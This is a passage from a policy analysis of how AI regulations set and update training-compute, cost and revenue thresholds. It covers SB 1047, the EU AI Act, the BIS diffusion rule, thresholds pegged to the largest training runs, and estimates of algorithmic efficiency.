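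A dollar threshold suits the other aims less well. At Epoch's rate, it rises about 1.5-fold a year in FLOP terms, while the largest training runs grow about fivefold, so developers would still train more and more models above it. If the aim is to hold capability constant, the threshold moves in the wrong direction. After three years of threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, $100 million would pay for a model as capable as one that would have needed about 90 times the compute $100 million bought at the start (3.3 × 27). To keep the threshold at the same number of FLOP, the legislator would have to cut it from $100 million to about $30 million over those three years.

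SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both a FLOP threshold and a cost threshold. The cost threshold would have made no difference at first, since any model above 10^26 FLOP would already have cost more than $100 million, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* in effect estimated. Once prices had fallen far enough, the dollar amount would have determined which models were covered, even if the agency had left the FLOP figure unchanged.

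Under the bill's second cost test, a fine-tuned model could still have been covered after falling prices had exempted new models trained with more compute than the fine-tuning used. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model if it cost more than $10 million. If the price of 10^26 FLOP had fallen to $50 million, a new model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP would have been exempt. But fine-tuning an older covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost $15 million, so the result would have been covered. The mismatch arose because the bill's two dollar amounts implied different prices per operation.

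### Which costs and which prices

A developer knows how many operations it has used, but their cost depends on which expenses it counts. It may own its chips, rent them under a long contract or pay the going rate for cloud computing. It also pays for staff, data, experiments and failed training runs. The estimate for Gemini Ultra shows how wide the range can be. It runs from $70 million to $290 million, and $100 million falls well within it.

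SB 1047 counted the cost of the computation, valued at the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. A company with its own data center would have used the same prices as one that rented, and a discount from a cloud provider would not have lowered the calculated cost. But developers would have done the calculation themselves, and their assessment only had to be reasonable. The bill did not specify which providers, chips or contract lengths to include in the average.

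A small difference in price can decide whether the law applies. The chips that the *Thomson* developers used have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and the developers achieved 30% of it in one training stage. At that rate:

- One chip performs about 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.
- A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 41 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour the run costs about $82 million, and at $3 about $123 million.

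These prices are only illustrative, but the second would put the model above a $100 million floor and the first would not. Training would cost $100 million at about $2.43 an hour. A developer that expected to be near that price would have good reason to use the lowest average it could defend. It could also delay training. If the price started at $3 an hour and fell by a third in a year, the same training run would then cost about $82 million and would no longer be covered.

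Epoch's trend is also an imperfect guide to how such a floor would move, because it measures chip performance per dollar of purchase price. SB 1047 used rental prices, which also depend on electricity, the provider's margin and current demand for chips. In a shortage, rental prices could rise even as chips improved. The dollar threshold would then correspond to fewer FLOP and cover more models, for reasons unrelated to their capabilities.

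Having to verify costs also removes much of compute's appeal as a metric, because an outside party needs an agreed price as well as the hardware records to check a cost. New York avoids disputes over price now that it has dropped its cost floor, but its compute threshold no longer excludes large models that have become cheap to train.

### Revenue tests

The current laws in California, New York and Illinois apply a money threshold to developers rather than models, reserving their strictest duties for developers that meet the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easier to establish than the price of a training run because companies already record it for their accounts and taxes. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a large company to avoid the duties by placing its models in a small subsidiary.

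California's $500 million threshold has no adjustment for inflation or economic growth. Maldonado reports that New York adopted California's language and that Illinois matches it, so none of the three states appears to index the figure. California requires a yearly reassessment of its definitions, but the reassessment does not change the amount automatically.

For now, the lack of an index matters little. If inflation were 3% a year, the $500 million revenue threshold would be worth about $431 million in today's money after five years, so the test would reach somewhat smaller companies. If the states used the merger formula and GNP grew by 4.5% a year, the threshold would rise to about $620 million. Either change is far smaller than the growth of training runs over the same period. A GNP index would work well for the revenue test, since GNP and revenue are both measured in dollars and no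 single developer controls GNP, but it would not change the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Even an indexed revenue threshold can miss important companies. Foer warned in the merger debate that a high-technology company can have little revenue and still own something that changes a market. Similarly, an AI developer can raise enough from investors to train a very large model before it has many customers. California's framework duty would not apply to that developer, whatever the size of its model.

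## Pegging the threshold to the largest training runs

A fixed sum of money buys more computation every year, but the largest training runs grow faster still. A legislator who wants the law to keep a constant distance from those runs can tie the threshold to them directly:

threshold = k × training compute of the largest run to date

The legislator chooses the fraction k once. If k is 0.1 and the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the EU threshold and half the American one. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* calls a threshold set this way a "frontier-connected threshold".

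In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies the duties to any new model at least a tenth as large. The threshold falls slightly behind between updates. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about half in three months, so the threshold drops from a tenth of the largest run to about a fifteenth before the next update.

The value of k also determines how long a model stays above the threshold. With k at 0.1 and the same growth, a record-setting model falls below the threshold after about 17 months, a model half that size after 12 months, and one a fifth that size after five.

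### Variants of the formula

The basic formula depends on a single training run. Several variants use more of the available data or older data:

- A fixed number of models. The law covers the N models with the most training compute, and the threshold is the compute of the Nth. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.
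- An average. The formula multiplies k by the mean of the largest three or five runs.
- The second-largest run. The formula ignores the record-holder altogether.
- A lagged value. The formula uses the largest run as it stood a year earlier, so developers know the threshold a year ahead. A legislator can raise k to make up for the delay. If runs grow fivefold a year, half of last year's largest run equals a tenth of this year's.
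- A trend. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall growth of training compute among frontier models, which they consider more robust than the largest run alone.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published Erben and colleagues' study, which Heim co-authored, in the same series as Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal. The Centre again did not adopt the study's views.

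### How many models the threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed and frontier-connected thresholds through 2028. They used Epoch's database of notable models, which has compute estimates for more than 450 models. They fitted their forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because Epoch adds models some months late and the data for that year looked incomplete.

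The forecast starts with the total computation AI will use, for training and everything else. The database implied that this would grow 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use implied 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning averaged the two, giving the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, which yields growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

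Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models. They assumed that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's total, roughly the range in past data. For the rest, they relied on a pattern in the data, where models ten times as large receive, as a group, about ten times as much compute. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest run therefore get about 90% of the total, and those in the next order of magnitude down get about 9%. They then drew models at random in each size range until that range's compute was used up, and repeated the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

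The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

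The number of models covered by the fixed thresholds keeps growing, while the median for the frontier-connected threshold stays between 14 and 16 a year. A regulator who wanted fewer models could set the threshold half an order of magnitude below the largest run, which would cover six to eight new models a year.

The contrast is smaller than it appears in the table, because the figures for fixed thresholds are running totals, while the last column includes only one year's releases. The median total above 10^25 FLOP rises by 48 in 2028, so the fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models that year as the frontier-connected one, rather than eleven times as many.

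The stable count also follows largely from the assumptions. If the largest run takes a share s of all training compute, a typical model within one order of magnitude of it uses about s × total ÷ √10. The number of such models is then roughly

0.9 × total ÷ (s × total ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s.

The total cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier depends only on s, the largest training run's share of total compute, and not on how fast compute grows. At 5% there would be about 57 such models, and at 50% about six. Kumar and Manning drew s from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, so their forecast could hardly show a trend. They interpret s as a measure of how concentrated the industry is. At 5%, as many as 20 developers could each train a model of the largest size. The workload under a pegged threshold therefore depends on how many companies can afford to stay near the frontier.

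Past counts varied more than the medians. The database has 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts fall within the method's intervals for those years, which Kumar and Manning regard as considerable evidence for the method. But they fitted it to data that included those years, so this is a weaker test than one on new data.

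Epoch AI's projection also assumes how many models will be near the frontier. Its median scenario has 11 models a year using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, and its two extremes have 3 and 56. Epoch found only a weak historical trend in this number, with a median of three models a year since 2010.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge several limits in their projections. Like Epoch's projection, their medians are probably too low because the database omits many smaller models. If smaller models received much more of the compute than the database suggests, the median for 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would be 359 instead of 165. They had only about six yearly values for some inputs, and they weighted the two growth rates subjectively; equal weights would give a median of 195. The legal workload could also differ from the count of models, because some models never reach the EU market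 and some companies that modify a model may take on duties of their own.

The evidence since then is thin but roughly consistent with the forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted 24 of them by the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. The same pace for the rest of the year would have brought the total to 42, close to the median forecast of 45. After Grok 4 was added to Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, Epoch's estimates put three 2025 models above 10^26 FLOP, which is the bottom of the forecast range. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

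Chip supply may also grow too slowly for the forecast to hold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To reach 4.1-fold growth in AI computation, companies would also have to use a rising share of their chips for AI.

### When one run is far larger than the rest

Suppose one developer completes a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's. With k at 0.1, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No other known model exceeds the new threshold, though Grok 4, the former record-holder, exactly equals it. Every other developer's duties end because a competitor completed a larger run.

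The variants react very differently. The next table applies them to Epoch's estimates, with k set to 0.1 wherever the formula uses it. The five largest runs with an estimate are Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26), Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) and Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2 × 10^25), which Meta was still training at the time of the count.

| Formula | Threshold before (FLOP) | Threshold after (FLOP) | Other models still covered |
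|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0 |
| Mean of the largest three | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2 |
| Second-largest run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Ten largest models | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9 |
| Largest run a year earlier | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25, then 5.0 × 10^26 | 5 for a year, then 0 |

Using an average helps little, because a run ten times the size of the others dominates the mean. A lag only postpones the jump. Pegging the threshold to the second-largest run or to a fixed number of models works well, because a single outlier, however large, shifts the ranking by only one place.

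Epoch estimates that the largest training run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that no run in 2024 exceeded it. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would therefore have stayed at 5 × 10^24 FLOP throughout 2024. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times as high. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have dropped below it. Of the pre-2025 models for which Epoch has a figure, only Gemini Ultra would have remained above it.

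### Planning, disclosure and efficiency

Erben and colleagues raise three objections to thresholds that follow the largest runs. One is that developers could not plan, because a large training run usually lasts two to four months, and in that time a competitor may finish a bigger one and move the threshold.

The largest run to date can never shrink, so unless someone corrects an estimate, the threshold can only rise while a developer is training. This means a developer that starts below the threshold will not be covered at the end. One that starts above it may spend money preparing for duties that then lapse, but this does no harm to the public.

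More seriously, a developer could avoid coverage by delaying a model's release. If the threshold on the release date decides coverage, and the largest runs grow steadily at fivefold a year, a model 20% above the threshold would fall below it after about six weeks. Legislators can prevent this by applying the threshold in force when training began.

The EU would need a rule like this anyway. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the threshold, and a provider can't know that while the threshold may still change. A lagged value also answers the planning objection, because the regulator can publish it well in advance.

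Erben and colleagues also warn that leading developers could disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. A company that announces a very large run brings that model under the law, but the higher threshold may exempt all its smaller models, which could include the ones most of its customers use. Another company might keep a record run secret so that the threshold stays low and its competitors remain subject to the law.

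Raising the threshold with a real training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $4 billion, at $2 per chip-hour on chips like those the *Thomson* developers used. Overstating a run's compute would cost almost nothing, and the disagreement over which compute to count makes it easier to do. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only figures it has checked.

A formula based on the second-largest run also helps, but only if it counts one run per developer. The two largest runs with a compute estimate, Grok 4 and Grok-3, are both from xAI, so xAI alone could have moved both first and second place. A rule that covers a fixed number of models has a similar weakness, because a developer could fill several places with slightly different versions of one model and push a competitor's model off the list. The law would therefore have to count training runs rather than product names.

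Erben and colleagues say strategic disclosure is also a problem for scheduled reviews and for continuous assessment by an expert body. But only under a formula does the announcement change the threshold by a known amount without anyone being able to question it first.

The remaining objection, which they consider the most critical, is that the threshold may miss models that reach the same capability with less compute. None of the variants resolves it, because all of them rank models by compute. With k at 0.1, a developer who stays just below the threshold needs a tenfold reduction in compute to match the largest model's capability.

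Savings of that size have already occurred. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new methods of training models to reason allowed developers to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. Epoch based this estimate on limited data, and the size of the effect depends on the test. But this saving explains why OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still get better results on many tasks, such as coding and search.

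The largest runs also do not reliably produce the best models. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. One example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch puts at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold designed to cover the leading models, set at one tenth of Grok-3's compute, would have missed it even though Anthropic made no attempt at evasion.

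Besides reasoning training, Epoch AI points to distillation and to the tools a model can use after release, such as web search and coding environments. Both make a model more capable without a comparable increase in its training compute.

Despite this, Erben and colleagues list pegging and twice-yearly reviews as two complementary ways to update the threshold. They point out that the Commission can still designate a capable model below the threshold. On that view, the formula only has to cover the largest models, because officials are responsible for identifying the efficient ones.

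### Who would supply the figure

Without an official series, a regulator would have to rely on outside estimates, which are weakest for the companies that matter most. Eight of the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count have no compute figure. All eight are closed models from OpenAI or Google, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch judged that they exceeded 10^25 FLOP but did not estimate by how much, so any of their training runs could in principle have been among the five largest.

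Existing estimates can also be hard to reconcile. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of its estimate for Grok 4. A few months later, it expected that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4. Unless xAI paid far less per operation, at least one of these estimates is substantially wrong.

Such errors shift a pegged threshold by the same factor. If the regulator had inferred the compute of the largest run from test scores, with Epoch's average error of a factor of 2.2, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could as easily belong at 2.3 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26. Epoch puts both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Ultra at exactly 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a small correction to the estimate for Grok 4 would decide whether they were covered.

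Following a trend instead of individual runs would avoid some of this, but the trend can include runs that never take place. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. A formula that extrapolated from OpenAI's models would have put the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in the year when OpenAI used less compute to train its new model than it had for the previous one. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI ranked first for overall capability in September 2026, but the largest training run Epoch lists is still Grok 4's.

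Mandatory reports could replace the estimates, and the EU already requires suitable notifications under Article 52. These would be enough for the basic formula, since the largest run always lies above a threshold set at a fraction of it, and the Commission would not need data on the many smaller models. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report the number and type of chips, the length of training, the expected utilization and basic facts about the model's architecture. The regulator could then calculate the compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the parameters and training tokens. Even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs, the two results usually differ by no more than a factor of two.

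The Commission would still have to decide when a run counts. Erben and colleagues recommend notifications three to four weeks before training, when training ends and when the model is final. The compute figure reported at the end of training is safer to use in the formula than the planned figure, because a failed or cancelled run could otherwise raise the threshold for everyone.

Notifications can also miss very large training runs, because a company may use the resulting model only internally or keep it out of Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared runs through cloud providers, a register of large computing clusters and whistleblower protections, but they doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements. An American state would need its own reporting requirement or access to the EU's figures.

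Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of the largest training run, which leading developers no longer disclose. If the law fixes k at 0.1 and the regulator announces a threshold of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, anyone can calculate that the largest run used 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Basing the threshold on an average of several runs, or rounding it to one of a few set levels, would reveal less.

### A US export rule with a moving benchmark

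US export law briefly had a benchmark that moved with other companies' models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the trained parameters that let whoever has them run the model. The controls on weights applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models with both civilian and military uses whose developers keep the weights private.

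The controls started at 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, they did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or to closed models above 10^26 that were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. As developers published stronger open models, more closed models would have become exempt without a new decision by BIS.

The rule also contained a numerical peg. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, a closed model built on an open-weight one came under the controls only if its developer had added more training than the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. In the formula above, k was 0.25, with 2.5 × 10^25 as a floor. The peg would have set the threshold once the leading open-weight model's training exceeded 10^26 operations.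 With Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, 25% would have been only 9.5 × 10^24, so the floor applied.

BIS chose a different reference point from the one Kumar and Manning study, and BIS's choice suits an export control better. Keeping a model's weights in the country achieves little if foreigners can download a stronger model for free. For the same reason, an outlier is less troubling. If someone publishes an exceptionally powerful open model, the controls stop covering many closed models at once, but by then those models' capabilities are available to everyone. This reasoning does not apply to duties such as incident reporting, which remain useful when a better model is freely available.

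The further open models lag behind closed ones, the longer closed models would stay controlled under such a benchmark. Epoch AI finds a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the lag were the same for other capabilities, a leading closed model would stay controlled for about half a year, compared with the 17 months that a record-setting model would stay above a tenth of the largest run.

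Nobody found out how BIS would have compared the models in practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, but that BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

The US government has since used a relative test with no numerical threshold. Its voluntary framework for testing advanced models covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to people who described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so officials or developers will have to decide case by case whether a model is close enough to the frontier to be covered.

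## Pegging the threshold to estimates of algorithmic efficiency

A threshold tied to the largest training runs rises even when developers learn to match those runs with far less compute. A legislator who wants to hold capability constant needs a threshold that falls as methods improve:

threshold in year t = starting threshold ÷ efficiency gain since the base year

The efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance has shrunk. If efficiency triples each year, the gain after two years is 9, and a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP falls to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

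The law could also express this rule as a fixed threshold for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since the base year. With a ninefold gain by the second year, a model trained that year with 2 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^25. It exceeds both a fixed threshold of 10^25 in effective compute and the falling threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 in ordinary FLOP. The two versions always agree because one multiplies the model's compute by the gain and the other divides the threshold by it. Both require a figure for the gain, which no developer's records contain.

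### How researchers estimate the gain

Most estimates start from a list of models with each model's release date, training compute and measured performance. Researchers fit an equation that links the three, then work out how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same performance.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured performance by how well models predict the next token in three standard collections of text. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had the data they needed. Their starting point was a scaling law:

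prediction error = A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ training tokens^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. To account for improvements in methods, they replaced the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow by a fixed percentage each year. The newer of two models with the same size and training data therefore has the lower predicted error. Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the yearly growth in effective compute.

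By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which other researchers usually round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pegged to this range, a threshold that began at 10^25 FLOP would fall to between 3.9 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

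The choice of equation adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues (2024) tried about 90 versions. When they pooled the ten that predicted best, the central estimate hardly changed, but the interval for efficiency's doubling time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which is equivalent to a gain of between 256-fold and 1.6-fold a year.

More recent work measures performance by test scores. Models soon reach the top of any one test (a "benchmark"), so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to place every model and every benchmark on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model pulls ahead. They then related capability to compute:

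capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that share the same methods and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is

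e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimates ranged from onefold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold. Much of this spread comes from k. The Llama 2 family implies about fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20-fold. The researchers could not explain the difference. A threshold based on this method would therefore depend heavily on which four models the agency used to estimate k.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability fell, without fitting a general equation. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from a composite index of benchmarks for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope of these lines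 implies a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and an average with subjective weights implies about 60-fold. The researcher expected a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

Later estimates have not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay reviewing the literature, finds error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling prices of open models. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold, but for models whose size and training data stay the same.

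### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread in estimates comes from how researchers measure performance. A model's accuracy at predicting the next token shows little of what a developer achieves in post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out in 2024. Benchmark scores include those improvements, but they can also rise because a developer tuned a model to the test. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought its result was too high, partly for this reason and partly because test questions increasingly leak into training data.

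The same reader pointed out that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The researcher replied that this is a form of algorithmic progress. That seems right for a law concerned with what people can do with a model, though some of the improvement comes from extra computation each time the model answers.

Post-training creates a further mismatch between the threshold and the index. The EU and the American states count post-training compute toward the threshold, but Epoch AI finds that no existing estimate fully captures the efficiency gains in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

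Researchers also measure different kinds of progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in the methods behind the most capable models. Catch-up progress is the fall in the minimum compute needed to match a level of capability that others have already reached. The law must track catch-up progress if it is to cover every new model at the original level of capability, because even one unusually efficient developer can create such a model. When Ho and colleagues (2025) looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

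The older equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Distillation makes some efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. Training it required the larger model, so a developer starting from scratch could not have used so little compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2025 because compute from outside the final training run may explain part of these models' performance.

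An agency has to decide whether its index should include efficiency gains from distillation, and the answer depends on which compute the law counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, even though a recital of the EU AI Act lists it, and would count a teacher model's compute only for the answers it produces during training. Under those rules, a distilled model's counted compute is very low. The threshold would then be too high to cover such models if the index ignored distillation, but too low for developers with no larger model to distill from if the index included it.

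The formula's most serious problem is that efficiency gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with both the LSTM design, common before 2017, and the transformer design that replaced it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times less to reach a more demanding level, and about 77 times less at the scale of training typical of 2017.

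Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help large models more. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

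These experiments also show that the rate depends on the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Legislators who set a threshold in 2024 would want to know the improvement over the methods of 2024, whereas a rate measured from 2012 includes the one-time gain from switching to transformers.

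### The thresholds each estimate would produce

The table applies four of the estimates to the EU threshold over three years. The example model at each threshold has 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Costs are for chips like those the *Thomson* developers used, at $2 an hour and 30% utilization, so 10^25 FLOP costs about $8.2 million.

| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | Threshold (FLOP) | Model at the threshold | Computing cost |
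|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 56 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | $305,000 |
| 6× | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 20 billion parameters, 390 billion tokens | $38,000 |
| 16× | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.5 billion parameters, 90 billion tokens | $2,000 |
| 60× | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 620 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | $38 |

At threefold a year, the law would cover the largest *Thomson* model, which took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

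A university department could reach the sixfold threshold, which is a little over twice 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that, during the development of GPT-3, the ability to do arithmetic suddenly appeared in later models at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better methods now get more out of the same compute, but using the formula would mean assuming that a new model trained with this much compute can match one trained with 10^25 FLOP three years earlier.

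If the threshold were pegged to an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 16-fold a year, a hobbyist with $2,000 to spend could cross it. With an estimate of 60-fold, a student could cross it by running one chip for 19 hours. Almost anyone making a serious attempt to train a language model would then have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks.

The highest threshold is 8,000 times the lowest. Even after one year, the MIRI researcher's 80% interval would put the threshold between 5 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 100. The two ways of calculating a model's training compute usually agree to within a factor of two, so uncertainty about the index would be much larger than uncertainty about a model's compute.

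It is also doubtful that models trained at the lower thresholds would be as capable as the formula implies. Ho and colleagues (2024) found no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones by applying every modern improvement. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but no direct comparison in their data showed such a gain. A statutory formula would automatically compound a steep yearly rate down to 10^19 FLOP, even if researchers had reported that rate only for models near the frontier.

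Even a moderate rate would greatly increase the number of covered models. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they will be 125 times as large after three years. If the threshold had fallen 216-fold by then, the ratio of the largest run to the threshold would be 27,000 times what it was at the start, and the duties would apply to every new model between the two.

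### SB 1047 and tests of equivalent performance

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 accounted for gains in algorithmic efficiency without specifying a rate of improvement. Its second test covered models whose training compute was "sufficiently large" that one could reasonably expect them to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 on commonly used benchmarks.

Because the clause refers to what one could expect from a quantity of compute, not to a finished model's scores, a developer could apply it before training, but would first have to estimate how far efficiency had improved. A developer could reasonably defend an estimate of either a threefold or a sixfold yearly gain. For a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2027, a threefold gain would put the equivalent of the original threshold at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would not be covered. A sixfold gain would put it at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP,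 and the model would be covered.

The reference model also did not exist yet, since the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, came out only in 2025. A developer or court applying the test would have had to predict the benchmark scores of a model that nobody had trained.

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the drafters added the performance test to "future-proof" the bill against efficiency gains. Stakeholders then argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version had a cost test instead. The paper mentions no specific objection to the performance test. Legislators may have dropped it because it was vague, because it would have covered more small developers every year, or both.

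A legislature could write a clearer version by naming an existing model and a fixed set of tests. An agency could then publish a threshold without estimating a rate:

threshold = least training compute with which any model has matched the reference scores

This is close to the method behind the MIRI estimate and shares its weakness of depending on a few models. According to Epoch AI, lines drawn through so few points occasionally imply gains of up to 30,000-fold a year. A developer that distilled a small model and tuned it to the reference tests could lower the threshold for everyone, just as the developer of a record run can raise a threshold pegged to the largest run.

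Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0, so the scale's formula predicts a score of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. More than two years of progress raise the predicted score by only ten percentage points. If the reference model already scores near the top, a much weaker model can appear to match it. A fixed reference level limits the problem, since the agency can choose tests on which the reference model answers about half the questions correctly. But developers stop reporting results on old tests, so the agency would have to run them itself.

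The choice of tests also matters, because a single score hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. Under SB 1047's wording, a developer close to the threshold could have emphasized the common benchmarks on which it expected its model to do badly.

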